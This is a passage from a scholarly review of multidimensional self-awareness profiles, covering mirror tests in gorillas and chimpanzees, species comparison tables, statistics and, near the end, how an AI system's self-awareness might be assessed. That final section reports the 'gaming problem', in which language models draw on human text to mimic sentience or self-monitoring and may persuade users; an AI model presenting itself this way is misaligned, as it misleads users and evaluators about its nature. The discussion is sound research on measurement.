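- the researchers use an anaesthetic or sham marking
- they put the mark where the gorilla cannot see it directly
- they control for its feel and smell
- they add control marks that the gorilla can see
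- they observe the marked gorilla without a mirror
- no people are present
- the researchers distinguish touches made in front of the mirror from touches made away from it

A study received five more points if gorillas used the mirror to inspect themselves, and ten more if they touched the mark while looking in the mirror. The maximum score for a mark test was 30.

Methods improved over the years (a rank correlation of 0.55 between method score and date), but better methods were not associated with more positive results (−0.13, which could easily be chance). If poor methods had caused earlier studies to miss self-recognition in gorillas, the better studies should have found more of it. Murray and colleagues conclude that differences in method alone do not explain the mixed results, and suggest that gorillas in general show no compelling evidence of self-recognition.

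The correlation may hide effects that cancel out. Long exposure to a mirror and a control for smell both earn a point, but the first should raise the number of passes by helping gorillas that can recognise themselves, while the second should lower it by preventing false passes by gorillas that cannot. Many of the studies also tested only one or two animals.

The total score is a poor guide to how much to trust a study because it also rewards positive results. A 1981 study by Suarez and Gallup tied for the highest methods score, with ten points. Its gorillas touched marks on their wrists but ignored those on their faces, so its total was only 33 per cent of the maximum. Francine Patterson's largely anecdotal reports on two gorillas, including Koko, earned only seven points for methods but 73 per cent overall. A profile should therefore record a study's findings separately from the quality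 of its methods.

### Four species on one scale

Comparing species also requires scores that mean roughly the same thing on every dimension. One possible scale uses the distinction between having information from one's own point of view and representing oneself.

| Score | What the animal does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Shows none of the abilities below in tests that suit it | An animal that keeps searching for food it has already eaten |
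| 1 | Uses information from its own point of view, without having to represent itself | A jay that remembers where it hid worms, and how long ago |
| 2 | Takes a fact about itself into account, such as its size or the strength of its memory | A macaque that declines a test when its memory is weak |
| 3 | Represents that fact as being about itself | A person who thinks "I don't remember" |

The next table applies this scale to the experiments on chimpanzees, dogs, California scrub-jays (called western scrub-jays in older studies) and cuttlefish. Khvatov wrote his criteria for bodily abilities and signals, but the same reasoning applies to the other dimensions. Evidence is strong if the result holds up when the main simpler explanations are tested, suggestive if at least one of them remains plausible, and insufficient if it is too weak to support any score. A range means results conflict. A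 question mark with "none" means none of these experiments supports a score. It does not mean that the species failed a test or that nobody has studied the question.

| | Chimpanzee | Dog | California scrub-jay | Cuttlefish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily | 2, strong | 2, suggestive | ?, none | ?, none |
| Social | 1–2, suggestive | 1, suggestive | 2, suggestive | ?, none |
| Temporal | 0–1, suggestive | 1, suggestive | 1, strong | 1–2, suggestive |
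| Metacognitive | 2, suggestive | ?, insufficient | ?, none | ?, none |

The chimpanzees' bodily score is based on the mark test, while the dogs' score is based on tests with openings and mats. The dogs score lower because they could have judged an opening by their eye level rather than their body size. On the social dimension, chimpanzees get a range because the barrier experiment and the earlier goggles tests gave mixed results. Dogs score lower because they failed a similar test. The jays score 2 because those that had stolen food protected their own, but they may have learned only that trays can move.

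The chimpanzees' temporal score is also a range, because they failed a test of memory for what, where and when, yet one chimpanzee, Santino, gathered stones for later. The dogs' score comes from their memory of what others did. The upper end of the cuttlefish's range depends on whether they remembered having seen or smelt their prey.

The grade and the score measure different things. The jays' memory of their worms has a strong grade because the evidence for it is good, but it scores only 1 because the birds could show this memory without representing themselves. More evidence of the same kind would not raise the score.

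Each score also describes what some members of a species can do. Fewer than half of Kopp's chimpanzees explored themselves in a mirror, and in the Dutch zoo a chimpanzee's performance with a mirror did not predict its performance on the obstacle task. A profile that combines the best result on each dimension may therefore not match any actual chimpanzee. A profile also depends on the animal's age. *Modelling developments in consciousness within a multidimensional framework* (Hansen, 2024) compares the profile of an adult animal to a single frame of a film. Some butterflies spend most of their lives as caterpillars, which have much simpler eyes, so a profile of the adult would leave out most of the animal's life.

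### Which species can be ranked?

Dung and Newen's rule for stronger versions of a profile ranks one species above another overall only if the first scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Mathematicians call this ranking a *partial order* because it can leave some pairs of species unranked.

Ranges make the rule harder to satisfy. To be sure that chimpanzees exceed dogs, the chimpanzees' lowest possible score must be at least as high as the dogs' highest possible score on every dimension, and higher on at least one. A question mark could stand for anything from 0 to 3. Chimpanzees and dogs tie on the bodily dimension. If the chimpanzees' true scores are 2 on the social dimension and 1 on the temporal one, and dogs score no more than 2 on metacognition, chimpanzees exceed dogs. If the chimpanzees' true temporal score is 0, dogs score higher on that dimension,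 so chimpanzees cannot exceed them.

With four species, twelve claims of the form "X exceeds Y" are possible. The scores in the table establish none of them and rule out only one, that dogs exceed scrub-jays. The jays score higher on the social dimension, though the evidence for that higher score is only suggestive.

Replacing the question marks with zeros would produce a tidier but unjustified result. If the upper ends of their ranges were right, chimpanzees would exceed dogs and scrub-jays, and also cuttlefish unless cuttlefish scored 2 on the temporal dimension. Apes would rank highest largely because the other species have more empty cells.

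Better data might still leave most pairs of species unranked. If scores on four dimensions were independent and never tied, the chance that one species in a pair would score higher on all four is 2 × (½)⁴, or one in eight. The chance is higher if species that score high on one dimension tend to score high on the others.

### Why the area of a radar chart misleads

Researchers often draw profiles as *radar charts*, with one axis for each dimension spreading out from a centre and a line joining the scores. The area of the resulting shape depends on the order of the axes, which is arbitrary, so it can mislead readers who take a larger shape to mean more self-awareness.

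With four evenly spaced axes, the shape consists of four right-angled triangles. If the scores in order are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, its area is

½(*ab* + *bc* + *cd* + *da*) = ½(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)

On a four-axis radar chart, scores of 3, 3, 1 and 1 enclose an area of ½ × 4 × 4 = 8 units. Putting the same animal's scores in the order 3, 1, 3, 1 reduces the area by a quarter, to ½ × 6 × 2 = 6 units.

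Reordering the axes can also reverse a comparison. Suppose species P scores 3, 3, 1, 1 and species Q scores 3, 1, 3, 1 on the same four dimensions. P's shape has an area of 8 and Q's has an area of 6, but swapping the second and third axes gives P the 6 and Q the 8. *Filled Radar Charts Should not be Used to Compare Social Indicators* warns against comparing areas for this reason. Area also exaggerates differences in scores, since doubling every score quadruples the area.

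*Optimizing Feature Ordering in Radar Charts for Multi-Profile Comparison* (Dorador, 2025) suggests ordering the dimensions to make the shapes least jagged across all the profiles. This makes a chart easier to read, but it doesn't make the area meaningful. Another design, the origami plot, keeps the area the same whatever the order. But any single number for the whole profile still implies some weighting of the dimensions, and a chart has no natural way to mark a value as unknown. A table with ranges is less striking but represents the results more faithfully.

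### Do different tests measure the same thing?

Chimpanzees and dogs both score 2 on the bodily dimension, but the chimpanzees' score comes from mirror tests and the dogs' from tests with openings and mats, so equal scores may not mean equal abilities. Giving both species the same test does not solve the problem, since a test that suits one may not suit the other. Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart (2020), in *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, point out that a comparison is meaningful only if the tasks capture differences in cognition and not in the testing situation. Researchers routinely check this for human tests but have rarely done so for animal tests.

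A basic check of a test's reliability is to repeat it on the same animals. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities*, a 2023 study, notes that for many animal test batteries, nobody knows whether a second round would lead to the same conclusions about differences between species. Unreliable tests can also make related abilities look separate. Suppose two abilities have a true correlation of 0.8, but each test's results correlate only 0.5 with a repeat of the same test. The expected correlation between the two tests is then 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.4. Researchers could easily miss a correlation that weak in a sample as small as the Dutch zoo's.

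Within a species, scores on different tests of the same ability should also correlate. If ferrets know their own size, for example, a ferret that judges round holes well should tend to judge square ones well, and perhaps gaps it can feel but not see. Khvatov asks for this kind of agreement before treating a module as real.

To compare species, he prefers contrasts between conditions to raw success rates. On the first trial of the obstacle task, the dogs' rates were 84 per cent and 44 per cent, a contrast of 40 percentage points. A restless species might leave the mat 95 per cent of the time when the toy was attached to it and 75 per cent when it was not. Its success rate would be higher than the dogs', but its contrast would be only 20 points, because its behaviour would depend less on whether its body was in the way. Contrasts also have a weakness, because an animal that almost always leaves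 the mat has little room to show a difference.

Two species may get equal scores for different reasons. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, a 2018 study, mentions a proposal that animals rely more on associative learning in test batteries, while humans are more likely to use rules. Researchers can investigate such differences by changing the task and seeing whether both species start to fail at the same point. If a dog and a ferret each wear a pack that widens them by a fifth, and both then refuse gaps they used to run through, they are probably using similar information about their bodies. If only the dog adjusts, their earlier equal scores were misleading.

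### Profiles of empathy

In *Animal empathy reconsidered*, Albert Newen, Maja Griem and colleagues apply many of these steps to a different capacity, empathy. They compare humans with rodents, great apes, canids (dogs and wolves) and corvids on five dimensions. Three concern what an animal registers about another: its feelings, its situation, and what it perceives or believes. The other two are flexible behaviour and social coordination. Each dimension has four or five features, which they score 0 (absent), 2 (weakly present) or 4 (strongly present) and then average. They separately grade the reliability of the evidence for each feature from 0 to 2.

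The averages ignore these reliability grades and treat missing evidence as zero. Rats, for example, average 0.4 for registering what others perceive or believe. They score 2 on one of the five features because they stay quiet while hiding in games of hide-and-seek. They score 0 on the other four, for which the table lists no findings. If each of those four scores could be anywhere from 0 to 4, the average could range from 0.4 to 3.6.

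The same choice affects the comparison of canids with corvids. Corvids average 4 for flexible behaviour and canids 3.2. Canids have no findings for tool use and score 0 on it, although Newen and colleagues say this feature doesn't apply to species whose bodies prevent them from using tools efficiently. Without tool use, both groups average 4.

They also give each group the highest score that convincing evidence supports for any of its species. The corvid profile combines crows that make tools, ravens that guard their food when a peephole is open, and jays that respond to what a partner wants to eat. No single species necessarily has this profile, just as no single chimpanzee necessarily matches the best results from different studies. For the same reason, the table of four species above leaves Eurasian jays' failures in similar experiments out of the scrub-jays' column.

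Newen's group argues that a species' profile should affect how we interpret a single act. Some rats free a trapped cage-mate before taking chocolate, and the group sees this as a simpler kind of empathy than a human would show by doing something similar, because rats show little sign of considering what others think. That reading is reasonable, but if a low score on one dimension leads researchers to interpret behaviour on another less generously, the scores are no longer independent, and a species with a few early failures could end up with low scores throughout its profile. Researchers could reduce this risk by grading each result before looking at the rest of the profile.

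The profiles are useful for making predictions. Newen's group expects rats to help less appropriately than humans when they must work out what the other individual knows or wants. It also expects dogs and corvids to respond similarly, despite their very different brains and ancestry. Experiments that did not contribute to the scores could test both predictions.

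## Do the dimensions occur together in cognitively capable lineages?

The dimensions of self-awareness do not always occur together in clever animals such as apes, crows, dolphins and elephants. Chimpanzees recognise themselves in mirrors, look for information they lack, and may use their own experience to predict what others can see, but several clever species do well on one dimension and badly on another. Researchers have also tested some of these animals far more than most others, so finding several dimensions in one species may partly reflect how much it has been studied.

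### Three hypotheses

The first hypothesis is that a general factor makes scores on all the dimensions rise and fall together. In the simplest version, the correlation between any two dimensions is the product of their correlations with the factor. Suppose bodily, social, temporal and metacognitive scores correlate 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 with the factor. Bodily and social scores then correlate 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and temporal and metacognitive scores correlate 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The product of these two correlations is 0.168, and it would be the same if we paired the four dimensions differently. An extra link between just two of the dimensions would make the products differ.

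A list of species with uneven profiles can't on its own refute the hypothesis of a general factor, because a general factor allows many exceptions. If two dimensions correlate at 0.5 across species and the scores follow a normal distribution, then in a third of all pairs of species, one species will score higher on the first dimension and the other will score higher on the second.

The modular hypothesis is that each capacity evolved to meet different demands. Animals that squeeze through burrows need to know their size, climbers need to know their weight, and hoarders need to remember their stores. If this hypothesis is right, a species' way of life should predict its score on a dimension better than its scores on the other dimensions do. But one way of life can make several demands. A sociable bird that hoards food needs a good memory and some skill at hiding food from thieves, so memory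 and social skill could be correlated across birds without a general factor. In that case, the correlation should largely disappear among species that live in similar ways.

Some dimensions may also be linked while others are not. Birch and colleagues suggest that richer integration over time helps a species evolve a higher grade of selfhood. If that integration is close to necessary for high selfhood, some species should score high on temporality and low on selfhood, but few should do the reverse. A general factor would make both combinations less common.

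Two older explanations of why great apes recognise themselves also predict which abilities should occur together. In 1995, Daniel Povinelli proposed that the ancestor of great apes was too heavy to move through trees with the stereotyped movements that monkeys use, and so evolved a representation of its own body. If this *arboreal clambering hypothesis* is right, self-recognition should occur alongside knowledge of one's own weight. Others argue that self-awareness evolved to help animals compete and cooperate with companions, in which case self-recognition should occur alongside social skill.

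### What would refute modularity?

Khvatov lists four findings that together would challenge his modular model: scores on all the modules consistently vary together as a single general factor; different tasks for the same module do not agree; the predicted dissociations do not replicate; and facts about the animal itself, such as its size, explain nothing beyond what simpler accounts, such as learning from rewards, already explain.

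Requiring all four findings would be a mistake, because the first two can hardly occur together. If scores on every task rose and fell together, tasks for the same module would also agree. The findings work better as separate objections. A strong general factor would suggest that the modules are not independent, and disagreement between tasks for the same module would suggest that the module is not one capacity. The fourth finding would raise a different problem, that the tasks don't measure self-representation at all.

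Khvatov expects some modules to work together in particular tasks, so a moderate correlation between two of them would not contradict his account. Metacognition is not one of his five modules, so it could be closely linked to memory of one's own past even if the five were independent of one another.

### Self-recognition and the body as an obstacle

Toddlers begin to pass the mark test and the obstacle task at about the same age, but performance on the two may be only weakly related. In 2007, Chris Moore and colleagues gave 18-month-olds a mirror task and asked them to push a toy shopping cart while standing on a blanket attached to it. The correlation between results on the two tasks was fairly low.

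Vanhooland and colleagues looked for the same link in the chimpanzees and gorillas at the Dutch zoo, and expected to find it in the chimpanzees. For two weeks, they left enough hand mirrors in each enclosure for every ape to have one. In the weeks before and after, they provided transparent plastic pieces of the same shape. They counted how often an ape touched or groomed itself while looking at the mirror or plastic.

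The researchers saw this behavior only 27 times. A chimpanzee called Erika accounted for 22 cases, and another chimpanzee, Tushi, for four. The last was a brief act by a gorilla that the researchers considered too little to show self-recognition. Erika had an unusually good reason to use the mirror because she was trying to drain a small abscess on her nose.

The gorillas were at least as interested in the objects as the chimpanzees were. The median gorilla handled them for more than ten minutes in total, compared with 14 seconds for the median chimpanzee. Jorg Massen, who led the research, suggests in Utrecht University's *Gorillas match chimpanzees in self-awareness study* that gorillas may do badly with mirrors because they avoid eye contact. But the gorillas in his experiment held the mirrors up to their faces, which counts against this explanation.

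In the obstacle task, the apes had to lift the lid of a box and hold it open to reach food. When the box was on top of a pole, an ape had to climb onto it and then move off the lid. Chimpanzees succeeded in 98 per cent of their attempts on average, and gorillas in 97 per cent. Among the 21 apes compared, the correlation between this success rate and the number of self-directed acts at the mirror was 0.12 (p = 0.59).

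This is weak evidence that the abilities are separate. Almost every ape scored zero or close to it with the mirror and nearly 100 per cent with the box, which left little variation to correlate. The chimpanzees were also old, averaging 35 years. In earlier research, about 80 per cent of chimpanzees aged eight to 16 showed signs of self-recognition, but only 35 per cent of older ones did. Some of the Dutch chimpanzees might have done better when they were younger.

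The box may also have been too easy to reveal differences in what the apes understood. They had already practised with it on the ground and while it hung from ropes, and they could watch one another. On the pole, they may have stepped off just because they felt the lid move under them. One result suggests that they anticipated the problem. When the box hung from ropes, they spent less time sitting on it than on a similar box with a hole in the top that they could reach through. But they could have learned this by trial and error too. Vanhooland and colleagues recommend a harder task.

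### Self-recognition and social skill

In 2019, another group of researchers gave chimpanzees a mark test and several tests of social cognition. The chimpanzees that showed evidence of recognising themselves tended to do significantly better on the social tests. The group compared two explanations of self-recognition in great apes. One is that it is a by-product of a form of self-awareness that evolved for social life. The other is that it depends on *secondary representation*, the ability to hold more than one model of a situation in mind, such as how things are and how they might be. The results as a whole fitted the social explanation better.

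The tests of perspective-taking, which are the most relevant to experience projection, gave mixed results. Scores on one of them, the back-turned test, correlated positively with performance on the mark test, but other comparisons showed no clear link. The samples were small. Using simulations based on their data, the researchers estimated that they had at most a 50 per cent chance of detecting a difference between groups on the back-turned test, and at most a 20 per cent chance on another. The correlations found in small samples can also be exaggerated, because only large ones reach statistical significance.

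Something that helps with every kind of test, such as youth or being relaxed around people, could also explain why the same chimpanzees did well with mirrors and on social tasks. Including nonsocial tests is one way to check this. Pope, Russell and Hopkins (2015) included them in *The association between imitation recognition and socio-communicative competencies in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, a study of 49 chimpanzees that used imitation instead of a mirror. They looked for signs that a chimpanzee was testing whether a person who was copying it would keep doing so. An animal might test its reflection in a mirror the same way.

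Chimpanzees that consistently recognised when someone was imitating them did better on social tasks but not on physical ones. This is some evidence against a general cognitive advantage. But a clear link with social tasks and no clear link with physical tasks does not show that the two links differ in strength, which researchers would have to test by comparing them directly.

The same problem arises when we compare the 2019 result with the Dutch one. The two experiments used different chimpanzees and measured self-recognition in different ways, and the Dutch experiment may have missed a real link between self-recognition and knowledge of one's body. Together, they therefore don't establish that self-recognition is tied to social skill and not to knowledge of one's body.

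### How much can 20 animals show?

Suppose an experiment with 20 animals finds a correlation of 0.3 between two dimensions. To estimate the uncertainty, statisticians usually convert the correlation *r* to a value *z*:

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)]

The standard error of *z* is about 1/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of animals. Here *z* is 0.31 and its standard error is 0.24. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95 per cent interval for the correlation from about −0.16 to 0.66. The experiment is therefore compatible with a strong positive correlation, no correlation or a weak negative one. The same calculation for the 21 apes at the Dutch zoo gives an interval from about −0.33 to 0.53. This second interval is only a rough guide, because the calculation assumes scores closer to a normal distribution than the apes' scores were.

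Unreliable tests make the problem worse. If each test correlates only 0.5 with a repeat of itself, a true correlation of 0.6 will appear as about 0.3. A study of 20 animals has only about a one in four chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 at the usual significance level, and an 80 per cent chance would require about 85 animals. A typical experiment on apes could therefore easily miss a strong link between two dimensions.

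### The pattern across species

Comparisons between species cover far more variation than comparisons between 20 apes in one zoo, but they have their own problems. The table lists some of the results that matter most for the three hypotheses.

| Animals | Good results | Poor or mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | Mirrors, the box task, looking for missing information | Memory for what, where and when |
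| Gorillas | The box task | Mirrors |
| Macaques | Declining tests when memory is weak | Mirrors, without special training |
| Capuchins | Tool use | Mirrors, metacognition |
| Corvids | Memory for hidden food, planning, protecting food | Mirrors, in most species tested |
| Dolphins | Mirrors | Declining hard trials, which simpler explanations may account for |
| Asian elephants | Stepping off a mat | Mirrors, where one of three touched the mark |
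| Dogs | Judging openings, stepping off a mat | Mirrors, judging what others can see |
| Cephalopods | Memory for what, where and when in cuttlefish | The same kind of memory in most octopuses, mirrors in octopuses |

The uneven results make a very strong general factor unlikely, but most of them come from mirror tests. If mirrors are a poor test for dogs and most corvids, these animals' abilities may be less uneven than they look. The best remaining evidence of unevenness is the capuchins' poor metacognition and the dogs' failure to judge what others can see.

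The difference between monkeys and apes in mirror tests is harder to dismiss. *Which Primates Recognize Themselves in Mirrors?* (Anderson and Gallup, 2011) reviewed four decades of research and found compelling evidence of self-recognition in most species of great ape but in no monkey. *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror* (Rajala, Reininger and colleagues, 2010) had argued otherwise because macaques with head implants inspected themselves in a mirror, but those monkeys could presumably feel the implants as well as see them.

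General cognitive ability doesn't easily explain this difference. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, a 2012 study of 13 macaques and five baboons, found that monkeys do about as well as apes on a broad set of physical and social tasks. Results also varied within a single domain. Twelve of the macaques followed a person's gaze more often than expected by chance, but only two did reliably better than chance at understanding a person's intentions.

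The table's entries for corvids and cephalopods combine results from several species. Among corvids, only magpies and Indian house crows have passed the mark test. *A comparative study of mirror self-recognition in three corvid species* points out that researchers have used very different methods with different corvids and have not replicated the passes. The difference between species may therefore come from the experiments rather than the birds. If it is real, related species with similar abilities in other areas differ in whether they recognise themselves, which would be evidence that self-recognition is separate from those abilities.

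Evidence for cetaceans is growing but still comes from few animals. Ars Technica's *Whatever the mirror test tells us, beluga whales pass it* (2026) describes a study in which two belugas at a New York aquarium, Natasha and her daughter Maris, showed signs of self-recognition. Because a mother and daughter that live together share genes and experiences, they are less informative than two unrelated whales. The result also covers only one dimension, so researchers would have to test belugas on the others to show that several occur together.

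### General intelligence in primates

There is better evidence that some cognitive abilities vary together across primates, though these abilities do not directly measure self-awareness. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates*, a 2013 review, reports that Simon Reader and Kevin Laland counted published reports of primates inventing new behaviour, using tools and learning from others. Species with more reports of one tended to have more of the others. Chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans, and capuchins accounted for 96 per cent of the reported cases of tool use, and they still stood out after the researchers corrected for how much attention each species had received.

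In 2011, Reader and colleagues extended this approach to 62 primate species and added two more measures, deception and obtaining hidden or protected food. All five measures were positively associated. The researchers inferred that high general intelligence had evolved separately at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and apes. This is evidence against the idea that primate minds consist entirely of independent modules.

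Self-awareness doesn't follow general intelligence closely. If it did, capuchins and macaques should resemble apes on every dimension. But neither monkey recognises itself without special training or conditions, and of the two, only macaques do well on tests of metacognition. A general factor might therefore link innovation, tool use and social learning without linking the dimensions of self-awareness.

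Direct tests give a less uniform picture of intelligence itself. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* describes earlier research by Esther Herrmann and colleagues, who gave the same set of tasks to children aged two and a half, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on physical tasks, but the children did better than both ape species on social ones. Herrmann's group took this as evidence against a purely general difference in intelligence, because such a difference should have helped the children on both kinds of task. The ravens in the later study did about as well as great apes on both, although most ravens do not show self-recognition.

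Researchers also look for general intelligence among individuals of one species. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (*General Intelligence in Another Primate*, 2009) gave a broad set of tasks to cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, and found evidence of a general factor. This doesn't show whether the same factor explains differences between species. One tamarin might outperform another because it is healthier or had a better upbringing, but neither would explain why apes recognise themselves and tamarins don't.

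### Shared ancestry

A correlation across species can look much stronger than it is because related species inherit traits from the same ancestors. Suppose four species of ape recognise themselves and do well on a memory test, and four species of monkey do neither. If the species were independent and half of them had each ability, the probability that the same four would have both by chance is one in 70. But the ancestor of the apes may have evolved the two abilities for unrelated reasons and passed both on. In that case, the eight species would not be separate pieces of evidence for a link between the abilities, because a single coincidence in that ancestor would explain the pattern.

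To test whether abilities evolved together, biologists reconstruct where each one changed on the evolutionary tree. A link is more convincing if two abilities repeatedly appeared together in separate lineages, or if losing one was usually followed by losing the other. Apes and corvids are a useful comparison because their last common ancestor lived more than 300 million years ago. *Convergent evolution of complex cognition*, a review of research on corvids and parrots, argues that these birds evolved a set of abilities like that of apes, including causal reasoning, flexible behaviour, imagination and thinking ahead. This makes it less likely that those abilities occur together by coincidence. It is weaker evidence about self-awareness, since most corvids fail the mark test.

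Even among great apes, the history of self-recognition is unclear. Humans and chimpanzees are more closely related to gorillas than to orangutans, yet gorillas are the ones that usually fail tests of self-recognition. The ability may have evolved once, in the ancestor of all great apes, and then disappeared in gorillas, or it may have evolved separately in orangutans and in the ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. Each history requires two changes, so we can't choose between them by counting changes. Massen also considers it an open question whether chimpanzees and orangutans have the same kind of self-awareness.

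If gorillas did lose self-recognition, their success with the box would suggest that they kept another form of self-awareness, so a species could have one without the other even if the two first evolved together. Gallup suggested that gorillas lost self-recognition because its disadvantages outweighed its benefits once they faced less competition for food and mates. Povinelli suggested that a change in the timing of their development removed it. The argument assumes that gorillas lack self-recognition and that the box task measures knowledge of the body rather than practice.

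### Uneven testing

Priestley and Wascher (2026) reviewed 89 studies of mirror self-recognition and related tests, covering 62 species from 17 orders. They found that researchers had tested large-brained species disproportionately often. They also warn that an animal's upbringing and personality can affect its results, so the individuals tested may not represent their species.

If one positive result is enough to credit a species with an ability, heavily tested species can seem to have several abilities together more often, even if no species has any of them. Suppose a species has neither of two abilities, and each experiment has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly suggesting that it has the one being tested. With one experiment on each ability, the chance of a false positive on both is a quarter of 1 per cent. With ten on each, it is about 16 per cent, because each ability then has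 about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false positive.

Concentrating on large-brained animals can also hide a real correlation. If scores rise together from small-brained to large-brained species, a sample of mostly apes and dolphins covers only the top of the range, where the differences may be mostly error. Testing more small-brained species would help with both problems, as long as researchers tested them as often and as carefully as they test apes. For example, the cleaner wrasse's controversial passes in the mark test would be unknown if researchers had tested only species they already considered clever.

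### One self-model or several?

Even if a species scores high on every dimension, its members might lack a single, integrated model of themselves. For example, an animal might judge its width with one system and the strength of its memory with another, without combining the results.

A correlation between individuals' scores on two tests of self-awareness can't settle whether the systems behind those scores are integrated. Good nutrition might improve both systems, and so make the scores rise together, even if the systems never exchange information. And if every healthy member of a species has the same integrated self-model, small differences between individuals on each test could still be uncorrelated.

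Birch and colleagues treat unity, the degree to which an animal's experiences belong to a single point of view, as a separate dimension with its own tests. In one, experimenters train an animal using one eye and check whether it can respond using the other. Pigeons can transfer what they learn from one eye to the other when they use the part of each eye's visual field that guides pecking, but almost none can when they use the part that looks upwards and to the side. A pigeon might therefore learn something about its own body through one eye that it could not use when looking through the other. A similar question is whether octopuses share information fully between their arms and brain.

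Transfer between the eyes is not the same as an integrated self-model. A more direct test would give an animal information about itself through one capacity and see whether the animal used it in another. For example, experimenters could fit a chimpanzee with a lightweight pack that it can see only in a mirror and whose width it can't feel. Later, without the mirror, it would have to choose between a narrow gap and a long detour. If it took the detour after seeing a wide pack and the gap after seeing a narrow one, it would have used its appearance in the mirror to update what it knew about its size. It would need to choose before bumping into anything, and chimpanzees that had seen the same packs only on another animal should not change their behaviour.

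The experimenters could then change the pack without letting the chimpanzee see how. If the chimpanzee looked in the mirror before choosing, but only when the pack might have changed, it would be combining self-recognition, knowledge of its size and something like metacognition. This would be much better evidence that the abilities work together than high scores on three unrelated tests.

Brain research could help identify what the capacities share. Hecht, Mahovetz and colleagues (2017), in *A neuroanatomical predictor of mirror self-recognition in chimpanzees*, linked differences in self-recognition to a bundle of nerve fibres connecting frontal and parietal areas involved in performing and perceiving actions. If the same bundle also predicted performance on tests of metacognition and body-size awareness, the three capacities might rely on some of the same brain circuits. But those circuits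 could serve attention or movement control in general, so the mirror-and-pack test would still be necessary.

### Data that could decide between the hypotheses

Researchers need to give the same individuals several tests of each dimension and repeat the tests. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* found stable differences between individual apes, which suggests that this approach can work for at least some abilities. No single zoo is likely to have 85 chimpanzees, so several zoos would have to use the same procedures. The tests should also be hard enough that scores don't bunch at the top, as they did with the box.

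Animals tested for self-awareness should also take tests unrelated to the self, such as learning which of two colours brings food. Otherwise, researchers could mistake general learning ability for a general factor in self-awareness. If two dimensions each correlate 0.6 with learning ability, they will correlate 0.36 with each other even if nothing else connects them. Only a correlation above 0.36 would then be evidence of a general factor in self-awareness.

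Comparisons between closely related species would be especially useful because they rule out many other differences. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Reflecting on Tests of Self-Awareness* describes a project that gives a set of tests to jays and ravens, which are closely related to magpies. Even if both species failed every test, that would not tell us much about apes or elephants, so the project page goes too far in saying that the findings could refute the idea of self-awareness in animals. But giving magpies the same tests would allow a fair comparison of the hypotheses. If magpies outperformed ravens and jays on most dimensions, that would favour a general factor. If magpies did better only with mirrors, while jays remembered more and ravens were better at judging what others could see, that would favour separate capacities.

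## How could an AI system's self-awareness profile be assessed?

Before researchers can assess an AI system's self-awareness, they have to decide what exactly they are testing. This is clear with a dog, which has one body and one life. Most of the relevant research concerns large language models, which developers train first to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, and then to answer questions and carry out tasks.

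### Model, conversation, character or agent

A name such as Claude or GPT can refer to the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that normally stay fixed while people use the model. It can also refer to a single conversation, or to the character that developers train the model to present, which may appear in a million conversations at once. An *agent*, by contrast, is a program that runs the model repeatedly, gives it tools and often stores notes for it.

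| What researchers assess | What lasts | What temporal self-awareness could involve |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers, until developers retrain the model | Information about its training and usual behaviour |
| One conversation | The text so far and the internal activity it produces | Using what it did earlier in the conversation |
| Trained character | A manner and stated values that recur | Tracking what stays the same across conversations that share no memories |
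| Agent with memory and tools | Notes, logs and files | Using its own record, and telling it from another agent's |

The choice matters most for the temporal dimension. A chatbot without stored memories can correct a mistake it made ten minutes earlier in a conversation but can't access that mistake in the next conversation. If a developer adds a diary, the agent can refer to the mistake months later, although its weights have not changed. But another agent could read the same diary, so referring to it doesn't show that the agent treats it as its own. To test that, researchers could secretly swap in a similar agent's diary and see whether the agent notices.

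The trained character is the easiest of these to mistake for a single individual. Birch calls the impression of one continuing conversation partner the "persistent interlocutor illusion". *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"* suggests having models step out of character so that users are less likely to infer consciousness from the character.

Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, recommend not deciding in advance which unit to assess, because tests of single drones may miss what a swarm can do. They also distinguish a lasting capacity from a state that a system enters briefly. One successful conversation shows at most that the system entered such a state. To attribute a lasting capacity to a model's weights, researchers would need to see success across many conversations and conditions.

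### The gaming problem

Unlike a chimpanzee that touches a mark on its face, a language model has learned from text that includes descriptions of the mark test and many sentences like "I'm not sure I remember". A model can produce that sentence because people often write it, even if nothing in the model tracks how good its memory is.

Birch and the philosopher Kristin Andrews call a version of this the *gaming problem*. They use "gaming" for cases in which non-sentient systems draw on human text to mimic behaviour likely to persuade people that the systems are sentient, according to York University's news site (YFile, 2023). The systems need not intend to deceive anyone. Even a system that aimed to convince users it was sentient might not be, since their belief could serve many other objectives, according to a notice of the essay by LSE (2023).

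Birch and Andrews are concerned with feelings, but the same problem affects tests of self-awareness. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure metacognition in people. Models rate how well statements about self-monitoring apply to them. A model could score highly just by answering as a thoughtful person would.

One way to assess an AI system's self-awareness is to score how it uses information about itself rather than how it describes itself. This helps only if the task requires such information. For example, a model might decline questions that people find hard without tracking whether it can answer them itself. Another way is to change something inside the model and see whether its report changes too. This helps because the model cannot learn from its training text what an experimenter will change on a particular trial.

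Success on such tests would be evidence that a system can use information about itself, but not that it has conscious experience. In Undark's *The Ethical Puzzle of Sentient AI* (2023), Birch points out that we do not know whether conscious experience requires a biological nervous system, and a self-awareness profile would not answer that question.

### Counterparts of the four dimensions

Each dimension has a rough counterpart in AI systems, although the tests must be different.

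| Dimension | Counterpart | Possible test | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily | A robot's model of its body, or an agent's ability to tell its own outputs and effects from others' | Damage a part, or plant words in the system's output | Make the same change to another system |
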